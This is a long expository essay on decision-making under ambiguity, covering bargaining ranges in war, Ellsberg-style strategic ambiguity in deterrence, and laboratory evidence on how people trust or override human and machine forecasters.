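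The reason is probably similar to the one that leads Nishimura and Ozaki's job seeker to accept an offer early. A player who quits a war of attrition knows how much she has lost, while one who stays in may face a rival who holds out for a long time. In the all-pay auction, a player who badly wants the prize can protect herself against a strong rival by bidding more. Ambiguity should therefore make people quit a standoff sooner, but it could make the most determined side spend more on an arms build-up that it has to pay for in advance.

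### The range of settlements both sides prefer to war

A government that gives up an island has conceded everything, but most disputes allow partial concessions. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and they could agree on the likely result without it. Let the whole prize be worth 1, and let country A win a war against country B with probability p. Suppose fighting costs them c_A and c_B, and a settlement gives A the share x.

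- A prefers the settlement to war if x is more than p − c_A.
- B prefers it if 1 − x is more than (1 − p) − c_B, which means that x is less than p + c_B.

Both sides prefer any share between those limits to war. This bargaining range is c_A + c_B wide. If A would win 60% of the time and each side's costs are 0.1, the range runs from 50% to 70%.

Now let both countries be unsure of the odds. They agree only that A's chance of winning is somewhere between p − e and p + e, and both follow maxmin. A judges war by p − e and B by p + e, since each assumes the odds that are worse for itself. A will accept anything above p − e − c_A, and B will concede anything below p + e + c_B. The width is now

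c_A + c_B + 2e.

With e at 0.1, the range runs from 40% to 80%. This matters most when the countries can't divide the prize freely. If the only defensible border gives A 45% of the prize, A would fight rather than accept it when its odds of winning are known to be 60%, but would accept it when those odds could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

The two sides can still fight when the range is wider, because each also has a reason to demand more. Suppose A can make one final demand and believes B follows maxmin. A will demand nearly 80%. If B actually relies on its best guess, it will let A have at most 70%, so they fight.

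For ambiguity-seeking countries, the effect is reversed. If both use alpha-maxmin with the same α, the width of the bargaining range is

c_A + c_B + 2(2α − 1)e.

At α = 1 this gives the maxmin result. At α = ½ ambiguity makes no difference, and at α = 0 the range shrinks by 2e. If war costs each country 0.1 and e is 0.15, two countries that each judge war by their best case (α = 0) have no settlement that both prefer to war. A would want at least 65%, and B would let A have at most 55%.

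The same deadlock arises if A puts its chance of winning at 75% and B puts A's chance at 45%. Historians often blame wars on this sort of mutual optimism. Fearon cites Robert Aumann's proof that fully rational people can't knowingly "agree to disagree" about a probability, which makes mutual optimism hard to explain among rational leaders who know each other's views. Ambiguity seeking can explain a deadlock without this difficulty. Leaders with the same information and the same probability range can still reach one because each focuses on the end that favours its own side.

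Insensitivity shifts the bargaining range without changing its width. Suppose country A would win 90% of the time, but both countries give this estimate only half weight and treat the rest as an even chance. Both then act as if A would win 70% of the time. The bargaining range for A's share falls from 80–100% to 60–80%, so the weaker country gets a better deal.

### Why uncertainty can also cause war

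The usual view in international relations is that uncertainty makes war more likely. Fearon traces this to private information. A leader knows her own army and her own resolve better than her opponent does, and she has a reason to exaggerate both. (His other explanation is that states may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.)

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, worked out which kinds of private information make war unavoidable. Their results cover every procedure in which either side can reject a settlement and fight, regardless of who makes the offers or how many rounds there are. The results are this general because any outcome of a bargaining procedure could also come from a simpler one in which each side reports what it knows and has no reason to lie.

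Fey and Ramsay show that peace is always possible if countries are unsure only about each other's costs of war. An arbitrator can offer each side a share equal to its known chance of winning, and both do better by accepting because fighting is costly. But they also show that a procedure that always keeps the peace can't let a country expect a better settlement because it minds war less, since every country would then claim to mind it less.

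Uncertainty about strength is more dangerous. In a simplified case, each country is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own type. Equally matched countries each win half the time, and a strong one beats a weak one 80% of the time, so a strong country expects to win 65% of its wars. If war costs each side 10% of the disputed prize, a strong country won't settle for less than 55% of it. A procedure that always avoids war must give weak countries at least 55% too, or they would pretend to be strong. Two countries can't both get 55%, so by Fey and Ramsay's result, no procedure can rule out war here unless the two sides' costs add up to at least 30% of the prize or an outside power adds at least 10% to it.

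Fey and Ramsay's countries know the odds that their opponent is strong and maximise expected utility. They do not face ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense, so their result is consistent with the maxmin result. If those odds could instead be anything from 30% to 70%, a strong maxmin country would assume 70%. It would expect to win 59% of the time and accept any share above 49%, so every country would accept an even split and none would have to reveal its type. Shared ambiguity about the odds can therefore push towards peace if both sides are averse to it, even though private information about strength pushes towards war.

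Even ordinary uncertainty doesn't always make war more likely. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a country that can pay to learn its own strength in secret before it receives an offer, for instance through military exercises. War is most likely when learning is moderately expensive, because the country making the offer then can't tell whether its opponent has learned anything, and it may make a low offer that only an opponent that has learned it is weak would accept. In the model, more uncertainty usually leads to more war, but it can lead to peace if it is large and mostly concerns the country's own costs.

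The maxmin argument for peace also depends on settling being the safe choice. It may not be when each side might strike because it fears that the other will, which Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose a country would certainly lose 15 by striking first. By waiting, it would lose 100 if its opponent attacked and nothing otherwise. If the chance of attack is 10%, its expected loss from waiting is 10, so it waits. If the chance could be anywhere from 2% to 18%, the same range that led the government to give up its island, the worst-case expected loss from waiting is 18, so a country following maxmin strikes first.

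A weak country that hides what weapons it has can face a similar problem. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjostrom model a small country that refuses arms inspections while a larger one decides whether to attack. This "strategic ambiguity" gives the small country less reason to build real weapons, but it doesn't always prevent an attack. Their "ambiguity" is again something that one side knows and the other doesn't.

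### Creating ambiguity on purpose

Poker players bluff at random so that their opponents can't read them. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy and normally assume it has definite probabilities. *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (Sass, 2013), a thesis that builds on joint work with Frank Riedel, also lets players use an Ellsberg urn. A player can commit to act on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn when everyone, including that player, knows only a range for the urn's contents. All the players are averse to ambiguity, but some still gain by creating it.

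Sass's main example comes from Joseph Greenberg's *The Right to Remain Silent* (2000). A superpower is trying to keep the peace between countries A and B. If either starts a war, the superpower can't tell which one, but it can punish one of them and support the other. A moves first. If both keep the peace, all three get a payoff of 4. The other payoffs are as follows.

| | The superpower punishes A | The superpower punishes B |
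|---|---|---|
| A starts the war | A 0, B 9, superpower 1 | A 9, B 0, superpower 0 |
| A keeps the peace and B starts the war | A 3, B 9, superpower 0 | A 6, B 0, superpower 1 |

Let P be the probability that the superpower punishes A.

1. If A starts a war, it gets 9(1 − P) on average. This is less than the 4 it gets from peace only if P is above 5/9.
2. If B starts a war, it gets 9P. This is less than 4 only if P is below 4/9.
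3. No single probability is both above 5/9 and below 4/9, so no known probability can deter both countries. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the superpower punishes each with equal probability and war is certain. A and B get 4.5 each on average, and the superpower gets 0.5.
4. Now let the superpower use an urn that makes P anything from 40% to 60%. A fears 60% and values war at 3.6. B fears 40% and also values war at 3.6. Both keep the peace.
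5. The superpower gets 4 whatever the urn contains, so it has no reason to change its strategy.

The urn works because the two countries fear opposite ends of the range. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* describes a model in which the United States gains from the same effect by making a promise to defend Taiwan that is ambiguous in Ellsberg's sense. In the model, China holds back as though the United States would fight, and Taiwan invests in its own defence as though the United States would not.

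Greenberg had in mind the talks between Egypt and Israel after their 1973 war. Sass cites the memoirs of Henry Kissinger, the American mediator, to argue that both countries feared punishment if the talks collapsed, and takes this as first evidence that the theory describes something real. The evidence is weak, because each country could have believed that it was the more likely target. Sass acknowledges that several theories without ambiguity also allow peace in this game.

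Ambiguity doesn't always help the player who creates it. Sass proves that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, ambiguity doesn't change what each side can guarantee itself. In other games, the target can sometimes protect itself with what Sass calls an immunization strategy, a mix of actions that gives the same average result whatever the opponent does. In one version of a coin-matching game, a player who shows heads one third of the time averages a gain of one third against any opponent, ambiguous or not. The government in the island dispute can get the same result in every case only by backing down, which is why ambiguity is effective against it.

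### Whether an opaque AI could serve as the urn

Sass describes a more realistic version of the urn, in which a tax authority chooses whom to inspect by a method so complicated that nobody can work out the odds. Even its own staff can't, so there is no point in bribing them. An opaque AI system could fill that role, and might do so better than a secretive leader, who knows her own plans and may give them away. Sass's theory doesn't cover a leader's secrecy, because it requires the player to know no more about the urn than the opponent does.

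A government that threatened its opponent with an opaque AI system would first have to give up the power to overrule it. Otherwise the opponent would consider what the government wants, and the system's behaviour would hardly matter. Greenberg's game shows why a government might want to keep that power. If war broke out and the superpower came to suspect A, it would rather punish A than draw from the urn. But if B expected this, B could start a war and hope that A took the blame.

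Giving an opaque system control doesn't make it a better threat than a simple one. Johnson describes the argument that an automatic system strengthens deterrence because its response is clear in advance, which reduces ambiguity. An opponent who knows that retaliation is certain has nothing to gain by testing it. The counterargument is that such a system also creates risks that no leader controls. Johnson concludes that these risks outweigh any likely bargaining advantage, although he says his argument is mostly deductive. He adds that when the danger comes from neither side, backing down may damage a leader's reputation less because the crisis is less of a test of wills.

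Opacity can also remove the reason to give in. The government in the island dispute backs down because doing so guarantees a payoff of −5. If the machine might miss the concession and carry out the threat anyway, with probability r, the expected payoff from backing down is −5 − 95r. Standing firm was worth −9.8 in the worst case. If r could exceed about 5%, backing down has the lower worst-case payoff, so a maxmin government stands firm. A threatener therefore needs a machine that is unpredictable when the target resists and reliable when it gives in, which is hard to ensure with a system that nobody understands.

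A machine that carries out a threat may also act by accident before the opponent has decided whether to give in. Schelling called this "inadvertent fulfillment", as when a watchdog bites someone who isn't trespassing. He supposed that the risk grows in proportion to the threat, so a machine frightening enough to work is also more prone to accidents. Suppose the threatener gains 10 if its opponent gives in and loses 100 if the machine acts by accident first, and that the threat otherwise succeeds. If the chance of an accident is known to be 7%, the threat is worth 10 − 110 × 0.07 = 2.3, so making it is better than doing nothing. If the chance could be anywhere from 4% to 10%, the threat is worth −1 in the worst case, so a maxmin threatener, who chooses the option with the best worst case, leaves the machine off.

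The threatener could learn more about its own machine by testing it. If it keeps the results secret, it has private information, and its opponent has reason to suspect a bluff. But publishing them narrows the range that frightened its opponent. Schelling saw a similar dilemma with secret weapons. A state may have to demonstrate a weapon to prove that it works, but the demonstration can help its enemy prepare a defence.

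## Laboratory measurements of attitudes to uncertain people and machines

Whether ambiguity makes an overseer halt a system, or a government back down, depends on their attitude to ambiguity. Experimenters have to measure this attitude because they can't derive it from theory. A single bet isn't enough, since the same choice can reflect different attitudes depending on what the person believes. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, give the example of someone who is indifferent between receiving $10 if it rains tomorrow and having a 40% chance of $10. That 40% is her matching probability for rain. If she believes the chance of rain is 40%, she is ambiguity-neutral. If she believes it is 80%, she is ambiguity-averse, and if she believes it is 20%, she is ambiguity-seeking.

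### Separating beliefs from attitudes

A second bet, on no rain, lets us measure her aversion to ambiguity without knowing how likely she thinks rain is. Her probabilities for rain and no rain must add up to 1, whatever they are. If her matching probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, they add up to only 0.9, and the missing 0.1 reflects aversion. A contract that pays out on failure distinguished the two engineers for the same reason.

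Two events can't reveal a-insensitivity, though. Someone who treats an 80% chance as 70% and a 20% chance as 30% still has matching probabilities that add up to 1. Baillon, Huang, Selim and Wakker solved this problem in 2018 by using three events, exactly one of which must happen. Suppose an AI system labels each scan "routine", "urgent" or "unclear". The experimenter finds a person's matching probability for each label on the next scan, and then for each pair of labels, such as "routine or urgent". If m_s is the average for the three single labels and m_c is the average for the three pairs, the indices of ambiguity aversion (b) and a-insensitivity (a) are

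b = 1 − (m_s + m_c)

a = 3 × [1/3 − (m_c − m_s)].

For someone neutral towards ambiguity, both are zero, whatever she believes about the system. Her probabilities for the three labels add up to 1 and average 1/3. Each label appears in two of the pairs, so the probabilities for the pairs add up to 2 and average 2/3.

Now take a person who isn't neutral.

| Bet on the next label | Her belief | Her matching probability |
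|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 0.53 |
| Urgent | 30% | 0.29 |
| Unclear | 10% | 0.13 |
| Routine or urgent | 90% | 0.77 |
| Routine or unclear | 70% | 0.61 |
| Urgent or unclear | 40% | 0.37 |

The averages are 0.317 and 0.583, so b is 0.10 and a is 0.20. Her matching probabilities for any label and for the other two together add up to 0.9, which is 0.1 short of 1. They rise by only 0.8 points for each point of belief, a fifth less than normal. If she thought instead that "unclear" had a 60% chance and the others 20% each, all six answers would change but the indices would not. An experimenter who offered her only the bet on "unclear" would have called her ambiguity seeking, because her matching probability for it, 0.13, is higher than the 10% chance she gives it.

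These numbers come from the neo-additive model with a lack of confidence (δ) of 0.2 and a pessimism (α) of 0.75. In that model, the a-insensitivity index (a) equals δ. Gao and colleagues explain that a can also represent the width of the range of probabilities a person considers. With an index of 0.2, a best guess of 60% comes with a range from 48% to 68%. A high index can therefore mean either that the person knows little about the system or that she is poor at telling likelihoods apart. Most theorists regard a-insensitivity as a mistake, but they still disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is one.

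### Betting on other people

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, used the method on 248 students in Rotterdam, who could win €15. One group bet on the letter on a card drawn from a deck with unknown proportions of A, B and C. Another bet on which of three snacks an anonymous partner would choose. The rest bet on a partner's move in a trust game. In this game, the first player can settle for €10 each or let the partner choose between a fair division of €15 each, a selfish division and one in between. At the start, each student picked a sealed envelope containing the question that would count for payment, so nobody could gain by answering strategically.

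| What the students bet on | Aversion (b): mean, median | Insensitivity (a): mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| The letter on a card | 0.07, 0.00 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| A partner's snack | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.20, 0.16 |
| A partner's move in the trust game | −0.05, −0.01 | 0.28, 0.28 |

The students showed statistically significant ambiguity aversion only for the card. They were a-insensitive in all three groups, and significantly more so for the trust game than for the card or the snack. Li and colleagues conclude that people don't dislike strategic ambiguity more than other kinds but find it harder to process.

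If matching probabilities rise in a straight line with beliefs, a student with the median indices for the card would treat a 10% chance of winning as 14% and a 90% chance as 86%. A student with the median indices for the trust game would treat the same chances as 22% and 79%. People would then rather bet on a partner when winning is unlikely and on a card when it is likely.

With the trust-game indices, the government in the island dispute would back down. It would treat a 90% chance that its opponent does nothing as only 79%, which puts the threat's credibility at 21%, well above the 13.6% threshold. However, the students played for a €15 prize, a far smaller stake than an island, and couldn't lose anything.

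Ambiguity aversion does sometimes affect how people deal with each other. In a 2019 study of trust games by the same three researchers, it reduced trust. *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior* reports that people who were more tolerant of ambiguity entrusted more money to an untrustworthy partner, though not to a trustworthy one. Tolerance of risk made no difference. Both results are consistent with the near-zero averages in Rotterdam, since individuals can differ widely around such an average.

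One explanation Li and colleagues offer for the averages, taken from Heath and Tversky (1991), is that people don't mind ambiguity when they feel competent to judge its source. A student may feel able to guess what another student will do, but not which card will be drawn from a deck of marked cards. Similarly, someone may feel able to predict what a chatbot they have used every day for a year will do, but not a new AI system that reads scans.

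### Comparing a person with a machine

*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could rely on financial forecasts from either a human analyst or a machine-learning system. The researchers paid participants according to their choices and measured their ambiguity attitudes and their beliefs about accuracy. Somewhat surprisingly, participants sought ambiguity instead of avoiding it. They were similarly ambiguity-seeking and a-insensitive towards the human and the machine. But they expected the machine to be more accurate, and this optimism predicted greater trust in it.

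The more a-insensitive people were, the less their trust followed their beliefs. Suppose someone thinks the machine is right 70% of the time and the human 60%. With an a-insensitivity index of 0.28, the average for the Rotterdam trust game, the ten-point gap affects her choice as if it were about seven points, and with an index of 1 it would have no effect. Financially literate participants were more a-insensitive, perhaps because they saw more ambiguity in financial forecasts than others did.

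Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo compared people and machines in a trust game, using a machine that reproduced human choices. Players trusted the machine more than they trusted people, although their ambiguity attitudes were the same towards both. Since the machine behaved as people did, a well-informed player would have had the same point estimate of how each would behave. The extra trust must come from something else, such as a mistaken belief about the machine or a dislike of being let down by a person.

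The evidence for that dislike is weaker than it once seemed. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people for the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would trust someone, and concluded that people are averse to betrayal. Li and colleagues show that attitudes to ambiguity could produce the same answers, and they found no betrayal aversion after measuring those attitudes separately. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Houser and colleagues that found no difference between betrayal by a person and a random decision by a computer.

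*On whom would I want to depend; humans or computers?* (Farjam, 2019) did find a difference. Participants preferred to depend on a computer's random output rather than on decisions that other people had made without knowing they would affect anyone else, even when both had the same distribution of outcomes. This seems to conflict with the finding that the Rotterdam students were more averse to the card than to their partners. But participants may still have expected different outcomes from the two, and someone who expected worse from people would prefer the computer even if their attitude to uncertainty was the same for both.

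In four experiments with 3,600 Americans, Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, found that investors revised their expectations less after an analyst's forecast if the analyst had used AI. The investors also found such forecasts less credible. People in the laboratory study, by contrast, were optimistic about machine analysts, but in both cases the difference lay in what people expected of the forecast. The two experiments that measured attitudes to ambiguity directly found no sign that these attitudes differ when the ambiguity comes from a machine.

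This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of opacity, because nobody can inspect a human analyst's reasoning either. Even if people are equally a-insensitive about a human and a machine they understand equally badly, they might be less a-insensitive about a machine they understood well.

### Dislike of complexity

It is also possible that people who avoid Ellsberg's ambiguous urn are avoiding something else that usually accompanies unknown probabilities. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested this with a bet that ambiguity can only improve. A player draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back, draws again and wins $3 if the colours match. If the share of red balls is p, the chance of winning is

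p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

The chance that two balls drawn with replacement have the same colour is exactly 50% if the urn is evenly split and higher for any other mixture. With 60 red balls and 40 blue, for example, it is 52%. For a bet on matching colours, an urn with unknown contents is therefore at least as good as one that holds 50 of each, and a person who judges each urn by its worst case has no reason to avoid the unknown one.

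Of the 708 Americans in the experiment, about 45% still valued the two-ball bet more with the known urn than with the unknown one, and 55% preferred an ordinary one-ball bet at even odds. On average, they valued the one-ball bet at 118 cents, the two-ball bet with the known urn at 110 cents and the same bet with the unknown urn at 101 cents.

Jabarian and Lazarus checked whether people had failed to see that an uneven urn is better. They told 179 participants that an urn held between 40 and 60 red balls, between 60 and 100, or between 95 and 100. Participants valued these urns at an average of 99, 132 and 208 cents, and 147 of them ranked the three correctly or treated some as equal. Yet this group avoided the unknown urn as much as everyone else.

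Participants may have misunderstood the bet on two draws from a single unknown urn, since they valued it about the same as one draw from each of two separate unknown urns. If they imagined that the urn's contents changed between draws, it might be mostly red for the first draw and mostly blue for the second, and the chance of winning could be far below 50%. Ordinary ambiguity aversion would then explain why they avoided the bet. Jabarian and Lazarus consider this misunderstanding unlikely because participants ranked the other urns well, but the data don't rule it out.

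Their leading alternative is complexity. They also offered a bet on an urn filled by lottery, with every mixture equally likely. This bet isn't ambiguous, because the chance of drawing red can be calculated as 50%, but the calculation takes two steps. People who disliked this bet also tended to dislike Ellsberg's ambiguous urn. Halevy had found the same in 2007, and almost everyone in his experiment who reacted to ambiguity also failed to combine the two steps correctly. In a later experiment, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found a much weaker link.

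If people dislike complexity itself, an AI system could put them off even when its error rate is well known, because it is hard to think about. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (University of Auckland, 2024) describes a study in which researchers told people that a financial AI used either "ordinary least squares", which fits a straight line to data, or "deep learning". People were more likely to trust the AI when told it used ordinary least squares, possibly because that method is simpler. They may also have thought it more accurate, so the comparison doesn't separate a dislike of complexity from beliefs about accuracy. If complexity does matter in its own right, publishing thousands of pages about how a system works could make overseers less willing to use it, while a single well-tested error rate would help. A hospital might also reject a program that was guaranteed to do at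 least as well as its doctors because nobody could say how much better it would do.

### Fear of people who know more

In most versions of Ellsberg's experiment, someone filled the urn and knows what is in it. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, argues that participants may be following a sensible rule of not betting against people who are better informed, which also helps used-car buyers avoid bad cars. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had suggested that the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment come from misapplying a habit of this kind. Chen tested the idea by having other participants fill the urn, so that the experimenter knew no more than the person placing the bet. People then preferred the ambiguous urn, reversing the usual result.

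The Rotterdam results fit Chen's explanation. The students were averse to the card, which came from a deck the experimenters had prepared, but not to the choices of a partner, which the experimenters couldn't know in advance. Li and colleagues' explanation, that students feel more competent to judge other students, fits the results equally well. An experiment by Oechssler and Roomets in 2015 fits Chen's explanation less well. They filled their urn by rolling balls down a board of nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing its purpose. Most people still avoided the ambiguous bet, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that the instructions described the aim as making the contents unpredictable, which may have nudged people away from that bet.

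Under this explanation, it matters whether anyone else knows more about an AI system than its user does. A company that sells a program for reading scans and keeps its test results secret knows more than the hospital, so the hospital has good reason to be wary. If nobody understands the program and all the test results are public, the hospital is no worse informed than the company, and Chen's result suggests that doctors might not mind the ambiguity.

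If people mainly fear better-informed opponents, an opaque machine would work less well as Sass's urn in a threat. The target would be less frightened of a machine that the threatener didn't understand either, and might even prefer the gamble to backing down. A threatener with secret knowledge of its machine would be more intimidating.

### Misunderstanding the choice

Some people may also choose the known urn because they haven't thought the problem through. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, offered people a bet on white from an urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, or a bet on either green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mixture of the two. Someone who follows expected utility never bets on white, because at least one of green and yellow must have a chance of 50% or more. An ambiguity-averse person may bet on white, unless she can let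 a fair coin choose between green and yellow. The coin gives her an even chance of winning, which she should prefer to 49% under almost every theory of ambiguity aversion.

Some participants had the explicit option of having a third party flip the coin after the draw, and others did not. Before choosing, some watched two short videos. One explained that the coin guarantees an even chance of winning whichever colour of ball is drawn. The other explained that the chance of winning is unknown again once the coin has landed.

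| Participants who bet on white | No video | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Without the coin option | 45% (26 of 58) | 58% (35 of 60) |
| With the coin option | 37% (20 of 54) | 23% (13 of 56) |

The videos contained no new facts about the bets, so any effect must have come from changing how people understood the bets. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people hadn't fully understood a standard description of the choice. They also argue that ambiguity aversion appeals to people on reflection, because the known urn became more popular where ambiguity aversion can justify choosing it and less popular where it can't.

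The evidence for the first half of that argument is weak. Without the coin option, the rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance. When participants saw only the video in favour of the coin, the share who bet on white fell to 27%, so the direction of the effect depended on which arguments they had heard. The clearest result is the difference between 58% and 23% after both videos, though Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. It suggests that many people knowingly avoid ambiguity but will accept a way to remove it. Up to 35% of participants may be in this group, while at least 23% made a choice that neither expected utility nor the usual theories of ambiguity aversion can justify.

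An overseer's first reaction to an opaque system may therefore be a poor guide to what she would choose after a careful briefing. The briefing could make her more or less willing to use the system, even if it told her nothing new about how the system works. This also complicates tests of explanations, because explaining an AI system may change how people understand their own decision as well as what they know about the system.

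### Doctors and policymakers

Professionals might handle ambiguity better than students and online volunteers. In April 2020, Gao and colleagues measured the attitudes of 127 American doctors and 130 other people, with $10 at stake. Participants bet on the daily change in new COVID-19 cases and on the stock market. The three COVID-19 events were a fall of more than 5%, a rise of more than 10% and anything in between.

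Doctors and the other participants were slightly averse to ambiguity, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants with a master's or doctoral degree were much less averse than those who hadn't finished college.

A-insensitivity was far more striking. On the stock market, the average index was about 0.81 for doctors and 1.05 for everyone else. On COVID-19, it was about 0.79 and 0.86, not a significant difference. Doctors therefore had no clear advantage on the subject closer to their profession, although few of them would have been specialists in epidemics. An index of 0.79 means that their average matching probability rose by only 7 percentage points from single events to pairs, when it should have risen by 33.

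These values are several times those of the Rotterdam students, and part of the gap may come from careless answers. Someone who answered at random would also score about 1, because their answers would on average be no higher for pairs than for single events. Gao and colleagues made everyone pass a comprehension question and repeated a question to check for consistency. They found no significant difference between the first and second answers across the group, but random answers would usually show none either. Stress may also have contributed. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people more a-insensitive, and doctors in April 2020 were under a lot of time pressure.

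Evidence on other professionals is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite studies, including Berger and Bosetti's *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, in which experts were about as averse to ambiguity as other people, but also older work by Hogarth and Kunreuther that found less aversion among professionals. Expertise therefore doesn't reliably remove ambiguity aversion, though betting on case numbers differs from making a decision about a patient or a regulation.

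If the doctors' a-insensitivity carried over to their work, it would matter more than their aversion. A doctor with an index of 0.79 would treat a program that is wrong 5% of the time and one wrong 25% of the time as if their error rates differed by only about four percentage points. Better evidence about an unfamiliar program would then do little to change whether the doctor used it.

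## Experiments on relying on or overriding an opaque system

Bets on cards and snacks reveal attitudes to ambiguity, but an overseer has to decide whether to use a particular AI system's output. She may reject it because she dislikes not knowing how likely it is to be wrong, or because she expects the system to be wrong more often than the alternative. Researchers designed most experiments on accepting or rejecting AI advice to answer other questions, so what each experiment shows about ambiguity depends on which factors it held fixed.

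### Algorithm aversion and the appeal of an unpredictable forecaster

In the 1950s, clinical psychologists were hostile to Paul Meehl's argument that simple statistical formulas could outperform their judgement. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that stories like this became received wisdom decades before anyone tested them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, particularly after seeing the algorithm make mistakes, and named this pattern algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues found that people can also prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's, which they called algorithm appreciation.

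Neither result isolates the effect of ambiguity. Watching an algorithm forecast gives a person evidence about its error rate, which should narrow the range of rates she thinks possible. If she avoided the algorithm because of ambiguity, watching it should make her more willing to rely on it, unless its mistakes also raised her estimate of the error rate.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, later proposed an explanation based on diminishing sensitivity to error rather than ambiguity. They found this pattern in nine studies with 4,820 participants. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

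This can make a worse forecaster more attractive. Suppose a person's disappointment with a forecast is the square root of its error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a disappointment of 2. A human who is perfect half the time and off by 12 the other half has a larger average error, 6, but causes an average disappointment of only about 1.7. Even someone who knows every probability will choose the human if they feel this way.

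In experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti, participants choosing between two forecasting models with the same average performance preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to be far off. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, participants in one experiment paid extra for that chance even though it didn't raise their expected earnings. In other studies, the researchers made the task less predictable, which reduced the chance that even an algorithm following the best possible strategy would make a perfect forecast. Participants then became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

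Ambiguity aversion would predict the opposite preference. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth, "You don't quite know what's coming with a human," and he sees this as part of the human's appeal. Someone averse to ambiguity should count that unpredictability against the human and choose the algorithm with the consistent record, as the maxmin engineer chose the well-tested AI system over the new technician.

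A-insensitivity could work in the same direction as a taste for variance, though. A person who puts 80% of the weight on her best guess and 20% on an even chance will treat a 5% chance of a perfect forecast as 14%. This might explain why some people bet on their own predictions. It is less likely to explain choices between two models whose performance people could compare directly.

Dietvorst also suspects, but hasn't tested, that people will be more forgiving of algorithms that learn, because they may believe such an algorithm could become nearly perfect. If he is right, people might reject a fixed formula and accept an opaque system that learns, even if the two have identical track records.

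### A known chance of a leak, and a range

The experiment on AI shopping assistants by Erlei and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, because it compares a known chance of a price rise (30%) with a range (10% to 50%). The researchers crossed these two conditions with three causes of the price rise: a lottery, a leak of data on the person's preferences, and a leak of demographic data, giving six groups of about 100 people. People in the lottery groups handed over the same demographic data, so reluctance to share it can't explain why those who faced a leak of it behaved differently.

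Fewer people chose the personalised basket when they were given a range instead of a known probability, but only when they faced a leak rather than the lottery. The main statistical tests compare the leaks with the lottery among people given only the range. Comparing the known probability with the range for the same leak is a better test of ambiguity. With groups of this size, the fall from about 50% to 42% for preference data could easily be due to chance, but the fall from about 50% to 34% for demographic data is larger than chance would usually produce. The evidence that ambiguity itself changed choices therefore comes mainly from the two demographic-data groups.

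Participants could also bid for a label that would guarantee no loss in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets, but people who had chosen the personalised basket bid 17.7 on average. They bid almost as much when they knew that the chance was 30% (17.3 coins) as when they had only the range (18.3), so most of the overpayment must have a cause other than ambiguity, although Erlei and colleagues take it as a strong preference for eliminating ambiguity. The range also didn't make people feel more betrayed by a leak, which suggests that it affected their expectations, or the weight they gave them, more than their dislike of leaks.

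The reluctance disappeared in the second round, when people who faced a leak were at least as likely to choose the personalised basket as people who faced the lottery. Those whose data had leaked in the first round were especially likely to choose it, and Erlei and colleagues suggest they may have become habituated or resigned. However, only people who had chosen the personalised basket in the first round could have suffered a leak, so part of this pattern may arise because they already differed from the others.

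Some other privacy research suggests the opposite. Erlei and colleagues cite an online experiment by Sachs and Schnurr in which people facing losses preferred not to know how likely a privacy violation was.

### Ambiguity attitudes and agreement with a model

If ambiguity affects how far people rely on AI, those who dislike it most should behave differently from the rest. Schmidt and Biessmann, in *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for such a difference among 248 online workers. The workers first chose repeatedly between a sure $0.25 and a lottery with a prize of up to $6.25. In half of the lotteries they could see the odds, and in the other half part of the odds was hidden. The researchers summarised each worker's choices with the formula

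value = (p − βA/2) × v^α,

where p is the chance of winning, A is the share of the odds that is hidden and v is the prize. An α below 1 means that the worker is averse to risk, and a β above 0 means that the worker is averse to ambiguity. With half of the odds hidden and a β of 0.4, a worker treats an even chance as 40%.

This β is a rough measure. A worker who guessed that the hidden odds were bad would also get a positive β. The measure also can't detect a-insensitivity, because every lottery with hidden odds had a true winning chance of 50%, where a-insensitivity makes no difference.

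The workers then judged whether 50 film reviews were positive or negative. One group saw only the reviews. The others also saw predictions from a model that was right about 80% of the reviews, and some information about how it reached each prediction. Seeing the predictions made workers agree with the model more often but didn't make them more accurate, mainly because they followed it when it was wrong.

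Risk-averse workers were the most inclined to follow the model. Ambiguity aversion made no significant difference, and Schmidt and Biessmann suggest that it may matter less for trust in machines than for trust between people. Their data can't really support that conclusion, because only 21 of the 124 ambiguity-averse workers weren't also risk-averse, or about seven in each of the three groups.

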